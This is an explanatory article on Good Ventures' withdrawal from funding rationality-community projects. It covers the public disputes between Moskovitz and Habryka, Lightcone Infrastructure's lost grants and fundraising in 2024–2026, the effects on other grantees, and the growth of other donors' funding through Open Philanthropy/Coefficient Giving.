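Commenters on LessWrong argued about the word "reputation". One, commenting on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, collected Moskovitz's own statements that the word was too narrow, and thought Habryka's summary left out important details in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. This commenter read Moskovitz as also feeling morally responsible for grants he had no time to check. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about specific misreadings while confirming the broad outline, and was uncomfortable with what his own words implied. Another commenter suggested that a donor might care about reputation mainly for what it brings, such as political influence and less time spent answering critics.

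Another listener took Habryka to mean that Open Philanthropy would make good grants if Good Ventures did not stand in the way. Habryka corrected this, saying he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world was bad even apart from its donor, though he was much less confident of that. His account is useful because he dealt with both organisations for years, but he is a former grantee with a low opinion of both.

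### Making room for other donors

Good Ventures hoped its departure would eventually lead to "healthier and more resilient ecosystems" with more sources of money. Moskovitz also had personal reasons to want more funders. Critics blamed him even for things Good Ventures did not fund, because there was almost nobody else to blame. He said his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave its board. He had hoped FTX was the start of a wider group of funders, and after it collapsed he became fixated on the lack of them. He also believed the movement had become less attractive to other donors as Good Ventures expanded into more unusual areas.

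Habryka believed the opposite, that the strange and neglected questions Good Ventures was leaving had attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He pointed to LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute, and research on decision theory and wild animal suffering. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these men would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Neither quoted any of the three donors. Even if Habryka was right about them, their support doesn't show how many other people the same ideas put off.

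Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging his attempts to bring in more money. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and then on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that donors besides Tallinn could distribute money to causes they considered important. He asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and running costs, not for the grants themselves. He said that about 14 months before the thread, after six months of delay, Open Philanthropy decided to fund only LessWrong, and that its staff never asked how much he needed. Lightcone stopped working on Lightspeed largely for that reason.

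A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for projects that helped Tallinn give, and doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have made the funding more independent. Habryka agreed that the refusal was "not a crazy decision", but thought years of discouraging remarks from staff and people close to them had done more damage. Moskovitz did not dispute the story. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. In a later conversation, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said he was proud of the work but thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been too cautious and opinionated about grants to fulfil its promise. More support from Open Philanthropy might therefore have produced less variety than he had hoped.

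The two men also disagreed about whether a new donor should work through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz wanted it to advise many donors, with Good Ventures as only one of them. Habryka thought its staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's interests even if someone else was paying, and that a donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of them away and start a separate organisation. Berger said Open Philanthropy was already open to working in the excluded areas with a new partner, but an anonymous commenter had heard that staff learned they were "not doing" certain work any more and were not told to look for another funder.

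Other participants noticed that the donors' aims might conflict. A large funder that worries about the whole movement's image can refuse to support things that would embarrass it. Ten smaller funders can't easily do that, and some of them may not care. One commenter recalled that FTX had quickly paid for projects that later made effective altruism and Open Philanthropy look bad. Moskovitz answered that spreading grants across funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time, and that other donors would also share the work of making and defending decisions. But he had already seen the limits of this with FTX, whose separate foundation had not protected him. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

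## What happened to the grantees and the program

The effect of the withdrawal on a grantee is the difference between the money it received and what it would have received if Good Ventures had stayed. A fall in income is a poor measure of this, because a grantee may lose several funders at once, and Open Philanthropy might have cut its grants anyway. Lightcone has published enough about its finances for a rough estimate. For most other grantees, there are only short reports, some second-hand.

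### Lightcone's losses before June 2024

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone worth $4.5 million over two years, according to a copy of the grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. The wiki marks this record as failing a source check. On its page about the next grants, Open Philanthropy confirms that it supported Lightcone in September 2022 but gives no amount. The $4.5 million figure is therefore probably right, though less certain than the later figures.

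The next two grants, dated October 2023 on the wiki, totalled $2.96 million over two years. Most of it, $2.59 million, was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 covered the rest of Lightcone's work. It was an "exit grant", a final grant that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder leaves.

Averaged over two years, Open Philanthropy's support fell by about a third, from $2.25 million a year to $1.48 million. Open Philanthropy made this cut eight months before Good Ventures' announcement. The exit grant supports Habryka's complaint that Open Philanthropy's staff had decided to fund only LessWrong. Habryka says Moskovitz was growing more concerned about his reputation around then, which could have influenced the exit grant, but nothing public shows that it did.

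Lightcone Infrastructure had also lost money elsewhere. In a November 2024 appeal for donations, it said it had shrunk from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one, and that most of the changes behind this began in 2023. Some of the $8 million may have been one-off spending on Lighthaven, a former hotel that Lightcone bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Either way, the fall was mostly over by June 2024, so the decision announced that month can't explain it.

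FTX's collapse explains more of Lightcone's financial difficulties. Lightcone returned around half of what the FTX Future Fund had given it in a settlement and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a company connected with that fund provided $1.7 million toward the settlement as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would then withhold half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The fund was already a difficult source of money for Lightcone because about half of the people who recommend its grants had typically recused themselves, often because they were friends with Lightcone's staff.

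Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone had lost two thirds of its funders since 2022 and that another sixth of the money would go toward the FTX settlement, leaving one sixth of the 2022 level. This treats FTX, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as equal thirds. On that assumption, FTX caused about 60 percent of the loss, counting the settlement, and the end of Open Philanthropy's grants caused about 40 percent. The June 2024 decision's share would be smaller than 40 percent, since that figure includes cuts Open Philanthropy had already made.

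### Would Open Philanthropy have kept funding LessWrong?

Rose was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided about Lightcone if Good Ventures had stayed. Renewing the LessWrong grant at the 2023 rate would have given Lightcone about $1.3 million a year. If Open Philanthropy would have declined to renew it anyway, Lightcone lost no money directly from the withdrawal.

The best evidence that it would have renewed the funding comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys of what had helped people in this work, one from 2020 and another from 2023 that about 350 people answered. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy weighted each answer by how much good it expected the respondent's work to do, then estimated how much each organisation had spent per point of impact. For the 2023 survey, it gave Lightcone only the number of times respondents had put each influence among their top four. Habryka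 divided these counts by the organisations' approximate budgets.

| Organisation or influence | 2020: cost per impact point (lower is better) | 2023: mentions | 2023: mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 | – | – |
| LessWrong | $46 | 40 | – |
| LessWrong plus Lightcone's other work | – | 55 | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | – | 90 | 5.0 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | – | 70 | 3.6 |
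| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 | – | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 | – | – |

LessWrong helped fewer people than 80,000 Hours did, but it was much cheaper to run. In 2020, only SPARC did better on cost, and that estimate excludes the value of its volunteers' time.

Lightcone published these figures while asking for money, and Habryka called his 2023 calculation "an abuse of numbers". Lightcone's first place means very little, because Open Philanthropy had rounded the counts to the nearest five. The 55 mentions could be 50, which would put Lightcone behind 80,000 Hours. Anyone who named both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work was also counted twice. The 2020 list covers only some organisations, partly because Open Philanthropy chose those whose budgets were easy to find, and partly because Lightcone removed one that had scored worse than LessWrong and had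 asked to be left out.

Rose thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly influenced careers in AI safety, and that the cost method broadly made sense. He doubted that it captured harm well, and pointed out that an average is a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. Users write most of LessWrong's content, so the site might lose little if its budget shrank. Rose guessed that its returns diminished perhaps three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, though he called this number "very made-up".

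It therefore seems more likely than not that Open Philanthropy would have given LessWrong some funding, though possibly less than before. It had much less reason to resume funding the rest of Lightcone, because it had just paid to leave. The withdrawal probably cost Lightcone between a few hundred thousand dollars and $1.3 million a year.

### Lightcone's finances in 2025 and 2026

Lightcone forecast that it would need $2.9 million in donations for 2025:

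| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1.4 million |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1.6 million |
| Lighthaven mortgage | $1 million |
| Other staff, software and hosting | $0.45 million |
| **Total costs** | **$4.45 million** |
| Expected income from Lighthaven | −$2.55 million |
| **Ordinary shortfall** | **$1.9 million** |
| Mortgage payment deferred from earlier | $1 million |
| **Needed from donors** | **$2.9 million** |

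Lightcone's fundraiser raised just over $2.1 million by the time it closed in January 2025. This was about $800,000 less than Lightcone needed, but Habryka had expected it to close or make very extensive cuts only if it raised less than $2 million. Lightcone attributed the deferred payment to FTX's collapse, so Good Ventures did not cause that part of the gap. But a renewed LessWrong grant of $1.3 million would have covered about two thirds of the ordinary shortfall, and Lightcone could have paid the mortgage without an emergency.

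Lightcone Infrastructure considered borrowing on bad terms against a neighbouring property it owned. It avoided this because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it more money in mid-2025. In its next appeal, in December 2025, Lightcone put its net spending for the year at $3.1 million, almost exactly what it had received in donations. Lighthaven had earned $3.2 million, more than forecast, but it had also cost more and still needed about $400,000 from donors.

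Other donors replaced the lost money in 2025, but not with anything as dependable as a two-year grant. Habryka doubted that the EA Infrastructure Fund would give again, because he expected its new leaders to be more wary of associating with Lightcone. Lightcone had come to depend less on Moskovitz and more on Tallinn, another very rich donor. A company Tallinn owned had also made a $20 million loan for Lighthaven, according to the FTX estate's lawsuit.

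Some of Good Ventures' money probably still reached Lightcone as rent. The training program MATS, which receives funding through Open Philanthropy, paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the venue's revenue. MATS has other donors, so there is no way to tell how much of this came from Good Ventures. MATS was about to move to its own space.

In its December appeal, Lightcone asked for $2 million to continue as before in 2026. It had less than a month's money in the bank, and Habryka expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to add 12.5 percent to donations of up to $2.6 million. It would have added 25 percent without the settlement arrangement.

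By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above the amount Lightcone needed to survive and well below its $2 million goal. The page belongs to one donation platform, so Lightcone may have received more elsewhere.

Lightcone's funding shrank, but its work overall did not. In 2025 LessWrong had its busiest year so far, and Lightcone's staff helped design the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The clearest setback was to its work on systems that help donors choose grants, a project meant to attract other funders. Lightcone did less of this work in 2025, largely because losing one large funder left it without money to develop the systems.

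### Other grantees

The forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* adds few confirmed losses among capacity building grantees. Someone connected with Manifold, a prediction market site, wrote that neither it nor its sister projects, the funding platform Manifund and the festival Manifest, had ever received money through Open Philanthropy. The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had at first found them hard to understand and later saw them as a risk to its reputation, partly because of Manifest's speakers. The projects therefore had no grants to lose, though they may have missed out on future ones. If Open Philanthropy did turn away from them, it did so before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal.

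The summer camps SPARC and ESPR are more likely to have lost funding, but Habryka gave no amounts for either, and Open Philanthropy has not confirmed his account. If he is right, the policy affected the program that had looked most cost-effective in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey.

The reply "This is false" came in an argument about right-of-center policy work, so it did not contradict any of these reports. Nobody in the exchange disputed that Lightcone had lost its funding.

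Rethink Priorities replaced the lost funding for part of its animal work more easily than Lightcone replaced its own. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, committed to supporting Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had also raised some money for research on digital minds, but had no long-term commitments for it. A new donor could fund the insect research without funding the rest of the organization, but it would be harder to support LessWrong without also supporting Lightcone and the community around it. This may be one reason Lightcone relied on many individual donors.

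### The program after 2024

The capacity building program continued but no longer funded the rationality community. In its report on 2024, Open Philanthropy listed grants for online courses, fundraising, career coaching, media production, career transitions and research mentorship, much the same things it had funded before the withdrawal. Alongside its call for proposals for programs and events, it opened one for work that builds capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI. One new grant supported a group of software engineers, organised by Arcadia Impact, who build tests of AI systems for the UK's AI Security Institute.

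Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical AI safety research, a separate program, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That increase is far larger than the amount Lightcone could have lost in the withdrawal. The field as a whole was not short of Good Ventures' money, although the website where many AI safety researchers discuss their results could not get any.

A count of the program's grants before and after June 2024 would not measure the effect of the withdrawal. Open Philanthropy's database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, so a group that Open Philanthropy helped find a new donor would appear to have lost its funding. The database also can't show grants that staff never recommended. If a student group dropped a rationality workshop from its plans so that it could apply for AI safety money, and got the grant, the database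 would show the grant but not the dropped workshop.

This makes the "chilling effect" hard to measure. Moskovitz accepted that it existed, but he was relying on Habryka's impression, so his agreement isn't independent evidence. In the thread under Good Ventures' announcement, Habryka offered to send Moskovitz examples as he noticed them.

Habryka later also worried that a group could lose its grant for criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz in public, though he agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics. Muehlhauser posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, because some people doubted that this was common. The examples suggest that grantees felt free to criticise the industry, but are little evidence that they felt free to criticise the donor. Habryka's own public complaints are weak evidence either way, because he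 made most of them after losing his funding.

Grantees who turned to the Survival and Flourishing Fund could face restrictions there too. In a mid-2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who has worked on Manifund, Habryka said that the fund had suddenly stopped giving its fast "speculation grants" to advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had expected these grants, and he guessed that $3 million to $10 million was delayed. He was planning a rival system that would show donors exactly which grants their money would fund before they committed it. He hoped to distribute about $10 million in a first round in August 2026 and then run one every quarter.

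### How much money came from other donors

Open Philanthropy was also looking for donors. According to Coefficient Giving, donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024. Their share of total funding rose from about 15 percent that year to roughly a fifth in 2025, when the total passed $1 billion, and the team that works with them grew from two people to ten.

In November 2024, before these figures were public, Habryka and Muehlhauser argued about how much this mattered. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and probably would continue to. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his AI governance team. Habryka agreed the share might be much lower there, but offered to bet that it was above 90 percent for Open Philanthropy as a whole in 2024. He wanted to exclude money other donors would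 have given anyway.

Muehlhauser pointed to an example, apparently the fund against lead poisoning. Habryka estimated that other donors were giving it about $20 million a year. He gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of that, or $10 million a year, compared with roughly $600 million from Good Ventures.

By Open Philanthropy's count, Muehlhauser was right, since 15 percent from other donors leaves 85 percent from Good Ventures. But the lead exposure fund raised $104 million in 2024 to spend over four years. If Open Philanthropy counted all of it in 2024, the fund made up most of the outside money. Spreading it over the four years would raise Good Ventures' share of 2024 giving to a little over 90 percent, even before adjusting for what donors would have done anyway. Habryka's figure of 95 percent was probably too high, though he might have won his bet, and by 2025 the figure was out of date.

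The total matters less to a rationality group than whether any of the new donors will fund it. In December 2025, Lightcone wrote that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone.
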